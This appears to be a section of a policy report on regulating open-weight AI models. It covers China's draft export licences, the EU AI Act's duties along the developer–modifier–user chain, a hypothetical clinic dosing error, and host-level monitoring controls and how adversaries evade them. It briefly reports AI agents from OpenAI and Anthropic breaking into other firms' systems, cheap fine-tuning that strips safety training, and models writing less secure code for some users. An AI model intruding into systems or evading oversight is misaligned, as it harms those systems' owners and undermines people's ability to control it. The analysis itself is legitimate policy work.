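The proposed prohibitions include certain AI tools for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure or defence systems. They also include models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. The licence requirement would apply to the weights, source code, key checkpoints (copies saved during training) and other core technology of any large model that met one of three tests:

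1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the global top ten on public evaluations at the time of export.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) checked the tests against Epoch AI's data. As of October 20, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four models had passed two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Counting parameters suits Chinese developers, who are short of chips and tend to build very large mixtures of experts that use few of their weights for each token. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, and could stop just below the threshold.

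The top-ten test would be much harder to avoid and to apply. The draft names no ranking body, and it allows models to be ranked on overall performance, performance in a specialised field, safety, training efficiency or worldwide use. A cheap and popular model of modest ability could qualify on use alone. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is far too small to meet the second test, so the top-ten test would probably decide whether its successors need a licence.

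The draft would also require a developer to get a licence to export a model it had trained on "important data", a class below core data, even if the data never left China. It makes an exception when important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several other conditions, or when the data are lawfully public.

### How the model would leave China

In Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis, the same restricted model could face different rules depending on what a foreign customer receives. The draft would not cover access through an API, an app or a website, which gives the customer only the model's functions. A supplier that handed over the weights would need a licence, even if it kept all the intellectual property, because the customer could then run the model independently. A developer that moved a restricted model to its own cloud abroad would also be exporting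 it, but might get an automatic licence because it would still control the copy.

The ministry would also leave out "lightweight" models on users' own devices, without defining the word. The term presumably covers a distilled model on a phone but not a compressed copy of a two-trillion-parameter model on a company's servers, and many cases in between are unclear.

谢 and 黄 (2026) covered the ministry's explanation for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The ministry said open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, so exports could basically go ahead as soon as a company reported them. Technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. Kimi K3 would therefore stay free to copy and modify, whatever happens to later models.

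The difference between the two provisions matters most for a new model. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains that a first release is not "already public", so a developer would have to use the automatic licence, whose procedures and eligibility criteria don't exist yet. That licence would not be available for prohibited technology. ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to publish large models before the rules become final.

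An automatic licence would slow releases very little if the ministry kept its promise. But every developer above the thresholds would have to report before publishing, and officials could later tighten the criteria without creating a new system. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke similarly reads the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing could stop the release of open models, although it isn't doing so now.

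One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, has applied since October 16. Exporters of any listed technology must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of it. The requirement also covers exports already under way. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's published answers, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Registration needs no approval, and ChinaTalk thinks its purpose is to give officials better data before they decide what to license.

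It is less clear whether putting weights online counts as licensing them for use abroad. The registration form covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, built on K3, while the registration duty was in force. More than two weeks later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the range of activities companies must register as unsettled.

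The consultation closed on November 15, and no final catalogue had appeared by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3, still treats the text as a consultation draft.

### Services or weights

The table compares the three measures for models that meet their terms.

| How the model reaches a foreign user | American rule of January 2025 (rescinded) | American letter of June 2026 (withdrawn) | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
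|---|---|---|---|
| Through a service on the developer's servers | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| As closed weights sent to a customer | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| As weights published for the first time | No licence | Not at issue, as both models were closed | Automatic licence |
| As weights already public | No licence | Not at issue | No licence |

All three measures would have restricted the private transfer of closed weights. Only the June letter restricted hosted services, and only the Chinese draft would require a license for first publication. The table compares unlike measures, though, because the letter was an emergency measure that applied to one company for 18 days, while the draft would be standing law for every Chinese exporter.

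Each government's choice suits its own industry. The leading American companies sell access to closed models, so most foreigners use those models through a service. Chinese companies became popular abroad by publishing their models' weights, which gives away much of the companies' intellectual property. By exempting services, Beijing would let these companies earn money from foreigners without handing over the technology.

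That could change what foreign customers get. Greenberg Traurig advises that a contract for a hosted Chinese model may be easier to fulfil than one that requires delivery of the weights. A ministry that chose a hosted model would depend on a foreign provider that could cut it off, a dependence many governments hoped to avoid after June. A ministry that wanted a covered model installed on its own servers, as in the packages Zhipu markets to foreign governments, would have to wait for its supplier to get a licence. Beijing has promised more convenience for members of its World AI Cooperation Organization, so they may have a shorter wait.

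### The encryption precedent

Until the end of 1996 the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies that sold abroad often shipped versions with short keys that were easier to break. The controls were much less effective at stopping the spread of code that was already public. PGP, a program for encrypting email, spread abroad soon after Phil Zimmermann released it in 1991, and volunteers later exported its source code legally by printing it as a book and scanning the pages overseas. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first. From January 2000 people could post encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government.

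The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites encryption as a case in which officials saw a misuse, sought a ban too early and never got one. It concludes that governments should regulate conduct rather than code. Export controls on encryption did, however, leave many foreign customers with weaker products for years. Regulating conduct also requires finding the person responsible, and investigators have few records to start from when a model runs on a private server.

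Encryption software is a good precedent for published weights. Both are files that anyone can copy, so refusing export licences cannot contain them once they are public. The notification system that the United States adopted in 2000 also resembles the automatic licence that China proposes, because under both a developer tells the government and then publishes.

Far fewer people can supply frontier models than could supply encryption. A competent programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics on an ordinary computer, so controls in one country could never cover much of what was available. Only a few companies can build and publish anything close to a frontier model, so a licence for first releases could affect a large share of the world's strongest open models, at least while most of them come from one country. That country is now China, which gives Beijing the advantage,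 and an American licence for open weights would miss most of the leading models.

The free-speech argument is also weaker for weights than for source code, because programmers write code partly for other people to read, and nobody can read billions of parameters. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

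The encryption precedent has little bearing on the June letter, because an encryption program such as PGP ran on the user's machine, and no company could have switched it off for everyone in an evening, as Anthropic did with Fable.

### Where a licence can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Export controls can still work, he argues, but only at the right chokepoints, where the technology has to pass through a few people or organizations that a government can identify.

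By that standard, chips are the best candidate for export controls until training ends. Closed weights are also a reasonable candidate. Normally only the developer and its cloud companies hold copies, and a licence can set conditions on where those copies go, though it would not stop theft.

Governments can most easily act quickly on a hosted service, as the June letter showed, but it is hard to restrict only the intended users. An order based on nationality shut out everybody. An order based on location would have been simpler to obey, though users in blocked regions can reach a model through intermediaries, as they did in Anthropic's chikungunya case.

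A licence can stop an open-weight model's weights from spreading only before they are published. After that, a government can still try to restrict the companies that host or support the model. The Chinese draft is therefore aimed at the right moment, but a licence that officials grant automatically would stop nothing by itself. Its value would depend on whether the ministry examined what a model could do before approving it. The draft's thresholds measure size, training compute and rank, so a developer could meet all of them without testing how easily a stranger could remove the model's safeguards.

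## Applying AI law to a chain of developers, modifiers and users

Once anyone can download a model, governments depend on the laws that cover making, selling and using AI. Those laws have to settle which legal duties each party has in a long chain of developers, modifiers and users. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on this.

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose model, such as Kimi K3, can do many different tasks, while a system is a product that uses a model, such as a chatbot or a program that suggests drug doses. The company that puts a model on the EU market is the model's provider, the company that sells a system is the system's provider, and an organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. OpenAI provides both the GPT models and ChatGPT, so a regulator can ask it about either. With an open-weight model, the three roles often belong to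 organisations that have never dealt with each other.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine and hiring, but did not change the duties on general-purpose models, the relief for open-source ones or the 10²⁵ threshold.

### What a model's developer owes

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A model with about a billion parameters would typically qualify, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Many models that run on phones are larger.

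The provider of such a model has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two. Those based outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there, as other foreign providers must.

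A developer that calls its model open source gets this relief only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) also cover publishing the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or limits the number of users. Meta's Llama licence set such a limit by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

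A developer also loses the relief if it charges for the model, but not if it sells optional services. A Chinese company that publishes weights under the MIT licence and sells access through its own service would probably keep the relief, because nobody has to buy the service to use the model.

The exemption makes sense for anything outsiders can learn from the files, but less sense for test results and known weaknesses, which a company building a medical product needs and perhaps only the developer has.

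### The threshold at which the relief ends

The relief ends at 10²⁵ training operations, above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Providers, including open-source developers, must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack.

A few open-weight models exceed the threshold. Austria's regulator estimated that training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German article on the rules. Meta released the model before the duties began in August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to comply. The largest Chinese model in the data ChinaTalk checked in October used about twice the threshold amount of computation.

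Two of the extra duties fit open-weight models badly. Reporting serious incidents is hard for a developer that cannot see how people use its published model, because it would have to learn of them from victims, researchers or the press. The duty to protect the model from attackers matters mainly before release, because anyone can download the weights afterwards.

The threshold counts only the computing power used in training. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a model can also gain ability during inference, for example by reasoning for longer or producing many answers and choosing among them, and that no existing threshold covers this. Better algorithms also weaken the threshold, as they do the American limit on rented chips, because training a model of the same ability takes less computing power each year.

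The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. It also listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

### When a modifier becomes a provider

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new one only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

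Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A developer that trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would have used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. A firm that modified the model would become a provider if it used more than a third of that amount, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning the model on one billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is one five-thousandth of that line. The fallback line for models below the systemic-risk threshold is about 80 times the firm's total, and the fallback line for models with systemic risk is nearly 8,000 times the total.

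| Further training of the 70-billion-parameter model | Operations | Provider if the original compute is known? | Provider if it is not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | No | No |
| 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | No | No |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | No | Yes |
| 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, a national programme that continued training this model on 100 billion tokens of its own language would be a provider if it could not estimate the original training compute, but not if the developer had published the figure. Developers can therefore spare those who adapt their models some legal work by disclosing how much compute they used.

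The first row is more worrying. A million tokens could be a hundred examples of a thousand tokens each, repeated ten times, which may be enough to remove a model's safeguards. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which ten hostile examples compromised the safety training of an OpenAI model for less than 20 cents. It calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous modifications are among the cheapest.

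According to Slaughter and May, compute is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the safeguards from a strong model could well cause such a change. The Commission's FAQ leaves little room for this reading, though, because it ties the exceptional cases to the one-third figure.

A much lower threshold would turn many hospitals and university groups into model providers, while people who strip safeguards to commit crimes would ignore the paperwork. Rules would be better aimed at people who openly publish altered models for others to use. These rules could depend on what the modification did, regardless of the resources it took.

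A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and added data, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

### Military, national-security and private uses

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as governments, and the 2026 amendments left it in place.

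The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European developer publishes an open-weight general-purpose model and an army fine-tunes it for intelligence work, the developer must still meet its obligations for the published model, but the army's system is outside the Act. If the army later lends that system to a civilian agency for ordinary administration, the Act applies to the new use. Police work is not excluded as such, and the Act treats many police uses as high-risk. However, the ministry responsible for a system will often be the first to decide whether its use concerns national security, and outsiders may not know the system exists.

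The Act also mostly excludes private use. Its definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. Someone who runs Muse Glimmer on a gaming PC as a hobby has no obligations under the Act, though criminal and other laws still apply.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, gained its full powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

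The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. One set covered safety, security and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

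The news site Arab48 (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among those that received requests. The Commission has not published the names, and a request does not mean that it has found a breach. The requests are the closest known case of the Office enforcing the Act against foreign open-weight developers, though it is not certain that any recipient published its weights. Open-source developers are obvious candidates for such requests because the training-data summary is one of the two duties that always apply to them.

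The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding. The Act lets the Commission require providers of general-purpose models to produce documentation, and each request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an approach in which the Commission starts with dialogue and uses its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails.

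The first investigation to become public concerns closed models. Euronews reported it in October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other firms' systems. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI had urged regulators to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). That is a sensible use of a small staff, but for now it means focusing mostly on closed developers.

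The Office would find it harder to enforce the law against an open-weight developer with no premises or assets in the EU. It could download the weights and test them without permission. It could impose a fine but would struggle to collect it. An order to withdraw the model would at best remove the official copy.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order covered DeepSeek's own service, so Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and run them on machines that sent DeepSeek no data, which also avoided the privacy problem behind the order.

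### A dosing error in a Danish clinic

A hypothetical case shows how these rules work together. A Chinese company with no office in the EU publishes the 70-billion-parameter model described above on an American hosting platform, under the MIT licence. In early 2027, a Danish firm fine-tunes it on one billion tokens of clinical text and sells it as an assistant that suggests drug doses. A private clinic in Denmark runs the assistant on a server with no internet connection. Some months later, the assistant suggests a dose that is far too high, a doctor accepts the suggestion, and the patient suffers kidney damage.

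| Party | What it owes | What an authority could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | A copyright policy and a summary of the training data | The public weights and the summary, but perhaps no technical documentation |
| American platform | No provider duties, since hosting a model does not make it a provider | The model's description, the upload date, file versions and any download records |
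| Danish firm | Certification under medical device law, a technical file, and reports of serious incidents | The fine-tuning data, test results and exact version sold |
| Clinic | Duties under medical and data protection law, and support for its staff's understanding of AI | The server, the patient's record, and the request and answer if the software saved them |

The Danish firm is the provider of an AI system but not of a general-purpose model, because its fine-tuning was 5,000 times too small. Its dosing assistant is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, so the AI Act classes it as high-risk. But the Act's duties for high-risk medical devices start only on August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by then, including new copies of the same version, stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August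 2030, a deadline that could apply if a public hospital bought the same product.

Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes critics who expect companies to hurry products onto the market before the new dates. In the Danish case, medical device law covers much of the gap left by the delay, since the firm needed a certificate before it could sell the assistant. A hiring tool built on the same model would face no equivalent requirement.

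Danish authorities supervise the assistant and the clinic, but only the Commission, through the AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. If the Danish authorities wanted to know what the Chinese developer had learned about the model's medical errors, they would have to go through the Commission. The developer could lawfully reply that it had no technical documentation, because the open-source exemption had removed the duty to keep any, and regulators would then lack that evidence.

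Investigators could still learn a good deal from the weights by giving the patient's details to three versions of the model: the published original, the one the firm sold, and the copy on the clinic's server. They would repeat each test many times because a model's answers vary.

- If the original often suggests the same overdose, the fault came from the developer, and the firm failed to catch it.
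- If only the firm's version does, the fine-tuning probably caused the error.
- If only the clinic's copy does, investigators should look at its settings, its reference documents and any changes its staff made.

This comparison would be impossible with a closed model that the provider had since updated. But it works only if the clinic kept its copy of the model and the request. An offline server sends no records to anyone, so if the clinic's software saved nothing, investigators would have only the patient's record and the doctor's memory.

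The firm can also help start a case against the developer. Companies that build on someone else's model have a channel for complaining to the Commission about the model's provider, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The patient cannot use the public complaints tool for this, because it does not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

Small changes to the story would move the duties considerably:

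- **The developer excludes the EU.** If its terms clearly rule out use in the EU, the firm that builds the model into a product there becomes the model's provider. Meta has excluded European companies from the licence for some Llama models. The Danish firm would then owe a summary of training data that it had never seen.
- **The clinic changes the purpose.** Suppose the firm had sold the assistant only for summarising notes and the clinic adapted it to suggest doses. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its new provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm would have to give the clinic documentation, known weaknesses and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.
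- **The firm starts selling after August 2028.** It would then need a written agreement with the supplier of the model, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. Free and open-source suppliers are exempt from this rule, but the exemption does not extend to general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments also made breaches punishable by fines.

It is hard to see how that last rule would work for a model that the firm downloaded. The MIT licence doesn't commit the developer to helping users, and the developer may not know the firm exists. The developer could argue that it never supplied the firm. If regulators rejected that argument, European medical companies would have a strong reason to choose models from companies willing to sign an agreement, such as Mistral or a cloud company that supports an open model.

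### What product liability adds

The AI Act lets authorities punish companies, but an injured patient has to seek compensation under other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies through national laws to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

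That would be hard for a patient with no access to the model, so the directive shifts some of the burden. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the maker refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. The delay to the AI Act therefore disadvantages this patient, who can rely on breaches of medical device law but not of the Act's postponed requirements.

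The Danish firm would be the main defendant. *The Open Weight Paradox* says this liability falls on those who deploy modified models, but the directive places it on manufacturers and on people who substantially modify a product and then supply it to others. The clinic is in neither group, so a claim against it would rest on Danish rules about medical treatment. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

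The Chinese developer would probably escape liability, because the directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But courts have yet to decide whether publishing weights to attract customers to a paid service counts as commercial activity. If the exemption does apply, the firm that built the model into its product is liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the product. That firm could not easily recover the money from the developer, because the MIT licence disclaims all liability.

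This gives the Danish firm a good reason to test the base model thoroughly, and its insurer a reason to ask how the firm tested it. But liability works only where a company that can pay damages has sold something. It would do little about someone who strips a model's safeguards and posts the result anonymously.

### Image tools on private computers

The 2026 amendments deal with open-source releases most directly in a new ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and covers developers whose tools are meant to make such material, as well as those whose tools foreseeably produce it "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack reasonable safeguards.

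This test suits open-weight models better than a compute threshold does, because it depends on what people can easily do with the model after release. Its weak point is the word "significant". Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples takes little computing power but some skill, and regulators have not yet had to decide whether that counts as significant. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, the corrections a developer can reasonably make depend on how it released the system, for example as open source.

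In January 2026 the Commission opened its best-known case in this area, an investigation into the social network X, after sexual images made with X's Grok tool appeared on the platform. It acted under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. Because X hosts the tool, it can filter it and remove the images. Nobody has that power over an image model on a private computer, and an owner who uses the model for personal reasons would not be a deployer under the AI Act. Police would have to rely on criminal law and would usually learn of the images only after the owner shared them.

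Labels are unlikely to help much. The Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial, but Tse and colleagues warn that people who run a model locally can avoid these marks.

### California and New York

American state laws concentrate on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

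Neither law has an equivalent of the EU's open-source relief, so a company that published the weights of a model above the threshold would have the same reporting duties as a closed developer. In practice, the laws hardly apply to the models that people download. ChinaTalk's check in October found no released Chinese model above 10²⁶ operations, and the base model in the Danish example is below that threshold by a factor of about 16. If the dosing error had happened in a clinic in Los Angeles, SB 53 would have placed no duty on the developer, the firm that fine-tuned the model or the clinic. The patient would have relied on medical and product liability law, and on whatever records the clinic's server had saved.

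## Where control is still possible, and who wants to use it

When a model's developer is abroad and its users are private, a government can still regulate the websites that store the weights, the cloud firms that run the largest models, and the companies that make the devices and run the app stores. It also chooses the AI it buys for itself, and it already supervises hospitals, banks and other trades that use AI. How much control any of these organisations has depends on the size of the model.

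### Few hosts or millions

Woodward and Rogoyski's figures imply that sixteen B200 chips, which could hold Kimi K3's 1.4 TB of weights, would cost $480,000 to $800,000. Most people who want K3 therefore rent access from a host, which a government can find. A 10 GB model fits on a gaming graphics card, and millions of people own such cards. The table gives sizes at 4 bits per weight.

| Model | Size | Who can run it | Where a government could intervene |
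|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.4 TB | Cloud firms and large organisations | Cloud hosts, chip sellers, download sites |
| GLM-5.3 | 160 GB | Anyone with a server or a strong workstation | Download sites, and cloud hosts for people who rent |
| Muse Glimmer | 15 GB | Owners of high-end gaming cards | Download sites, mostly in the first hours |
| Typical phone model | 2 GB | Owners of flagship phones | Device makers and app stores, if the model comes with an app |

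Mid-sized models are especially hard to regulate. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX relied most on DeepSeek's Flash models. A heavily compressed version of one of them, V4 Flash, fits on an expensive laptop, so a rule for cloud hosts would miss attackers who ran it themselves.

Controls that work only on very large models also give only temporary protection. Going by Epoch AI's estimate for gaming cards, they probably delay ordinary users' access to similar capabilities by 6 to 12 months, and by more for long autonomous tasks.

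### What a host could do today

Ansari listed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of a model and rated how ready each is. For fifteen of them, commercial technology already exists at a major provider. They include counting each customer's tokens, checking account identity, filtering answers, limiting the rate of requests and cutting off access.

Two more methods could be ready in two to three years. One would log which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses, as a clue to the kind of work it is doing. The other would run the model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which software it is running. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer, and hardware certificates attached to each answer, need five to ten years of research. Ansari calls the last method, monitoring the energy and cost of each request, speculative.

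A "deployable" rating means that a provider already uses the technology, not that it would stop a determined opponent. Ansari therefore rated all twenty controls again against twelve kinds of opponent, defined by three levels of resources and four roles: developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner. Thirteen controls are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a state-level user. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Seventeen fail outright because they work on a provider's platform, and such a state doesn't need one.

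The other three get partial credit, which looks too generous for limits on the rate of requests. Ansari argues that these limits would still constrain such a state because it has to use a commercial platform to operate at scale, but a state with its own data centre does not have to.

Fine-tuning defeats the safeguards inside a model but not those outside it. If someone fine-tunes GLM-5.3 to stop refusing requests and then runs it through a cloud service, the host can still filter its answers and close their account.

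The ratings are one researcher's judgment. A second person rated the readiness of seven controls and agreed on five, but nobody checked the ratings against adversaries. The study relies on documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it is a good inventory of what a large host could do but provides little evidence about private servers.

### Cloud hosts and download sites

Ansari considers cloud platforms the strongest place to apply these controls. Ten of the twenty controls would be central tools there, compared with seven for a national regulator and one for an industry that regulates itself. A platform can add its own controls to somebody else's model. Google, for example, checks for child sexual abuse in images that its cloud customers send to Claude, on top of Anthropic's own filtering. For certain advanced models, Google also keeps prompts and answers for 60 days.

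A law could require the same of any company that sells access to Kimi K3, along with identity checks and reports of suspicious use. This would cover people who rent the model as a finished service. A customer could avoid it by renting only the chips and installing K3 themselves, in which case the cloud firm might know only that someone had rented sixteen B200s. The customer could also move to a host in another country.

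Banks face a similar problem with money laundering. They have to identify customers and report suspicious payments under standards that more than 200 jurisdictions apply. Ansari argues that international coordination limits evasion of those rules, and AI hosting has no comparable coordination.

Moonshot has kept some control over K3's hosts. Its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company, according to Sharma (2026) in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. Moonshot should therefore know who its biggest hosts are, and a government could approach Moonshot or those hosts. GLM-5.3's MIT licence has no such condition.

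Governments could require download sites to demand safety test results before listing a powerful model, check who downloads it, or remove it on order. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Sites can't examine them all, so a workable rule would cover the few new base models above some level of ability. It would stop many casual users and most companies, which don't want to break the law.

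People who know where to look would download the models from a mirror. File size would slow them down a little. Over a 100-megabit connection, K3 takes about 31 hours to download, compared with 13 minutes for a 10 GB model.

### Devices, government buyers and regulated trades

App stores could refuse apps that contain or fetch a listed model, much as DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian stores in 2025. This would work best on phones, where most people install software only from the store. On a laptop, people can install programs such as Ollama and LM Studio from the web, and these will run almost any model file that fits in memory. To block a few models there, a government would have to impose a severe restriction, either banning tools that many people use for harmless models or requiring computers to run only approved files.

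Governments have the firmest control over their own purchases, whatever the model's size. Sharma reports that the December 2025 defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. A buyer can extend such a rule to its contractors. A contractor could evade it by not disclosing that its product is built on Qwen, but a buyer that required the weights could compare them with Qwen's.

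There is a reasonable case for treating Chinese models differently here. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which they were far easier to manipulate than American models, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. Even the libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, which opposes restrictions on open models, accepts that concerns about Chinese ones in certain infrastructure may be valid.

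Regulated trades are the other place where size matters little. A hospital, bank or law firm has a licence or reputation to lose, so its regulator could require it to record the exact version of each model, where it came from, how it performed after fine-tuning, and what staff asked it. Such a rule would have preserved the evidence missing in the Danish clinic. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* already describes a model's origin as an issue in vetting suppliers and disclosing evidence in lawsuits.

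Staff can get around these rules by using unapproved tools. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, cited in *The Open Weight Paradox*, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. An employer can block a website, but it may never notice a small model on an employee's own laptop.

### What Washington has considered and adopted

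The argument over hosting became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on some tests and the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies whose distillation amounted to theft could face sanctions or be put on the government's Entity List, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Sharma reports that the administration was also weighing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

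American firms often need a licence to supply goods, software or technology to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Downloading a listed company's published model weights is different, because someone who downloads a file supplies nothing to its developer. SiliconANGLE therefore overstates the effect on published weights when it describes a listing as effectively banning American companies from using the developer's models without a licence. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025, and Hugging Face was running Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July 2026.

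**Sanctions.** The Treasury can forbid Americans to do business with a named company. Sanctions on Moonshot could therefore stop a large American host from signing the agreement that K3's licence requires. They would have less effect on a model released under the MIT licence, which requires no such agreement.

**Liability for hosts** would most directly affect the use of Chinese models, since Amazon, Microsoft and specialist hosts would probably drop them rather than risk lawsuits. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American company runs on its own servers, one that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Any rule based on nationality would have to answer such questions, including for models like K2-Think, which comes from Abu Dhabi but is built on the Chinese model Qwen.

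By early December, the government had adopted narrower measures. Congress had restricted only the government's own use and purchases. The November rule limits the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad, which affects future models but not the hosting of existing ones. A voluntary federal safety review for the most capable models apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

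The chip rule may already be slowing Chinese releases. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was behind schedule. The report said the rule could push the release into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power. Both accounts come from unnamed sources, and GLM-5.5 may be late for other reasons.

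### The case for limits

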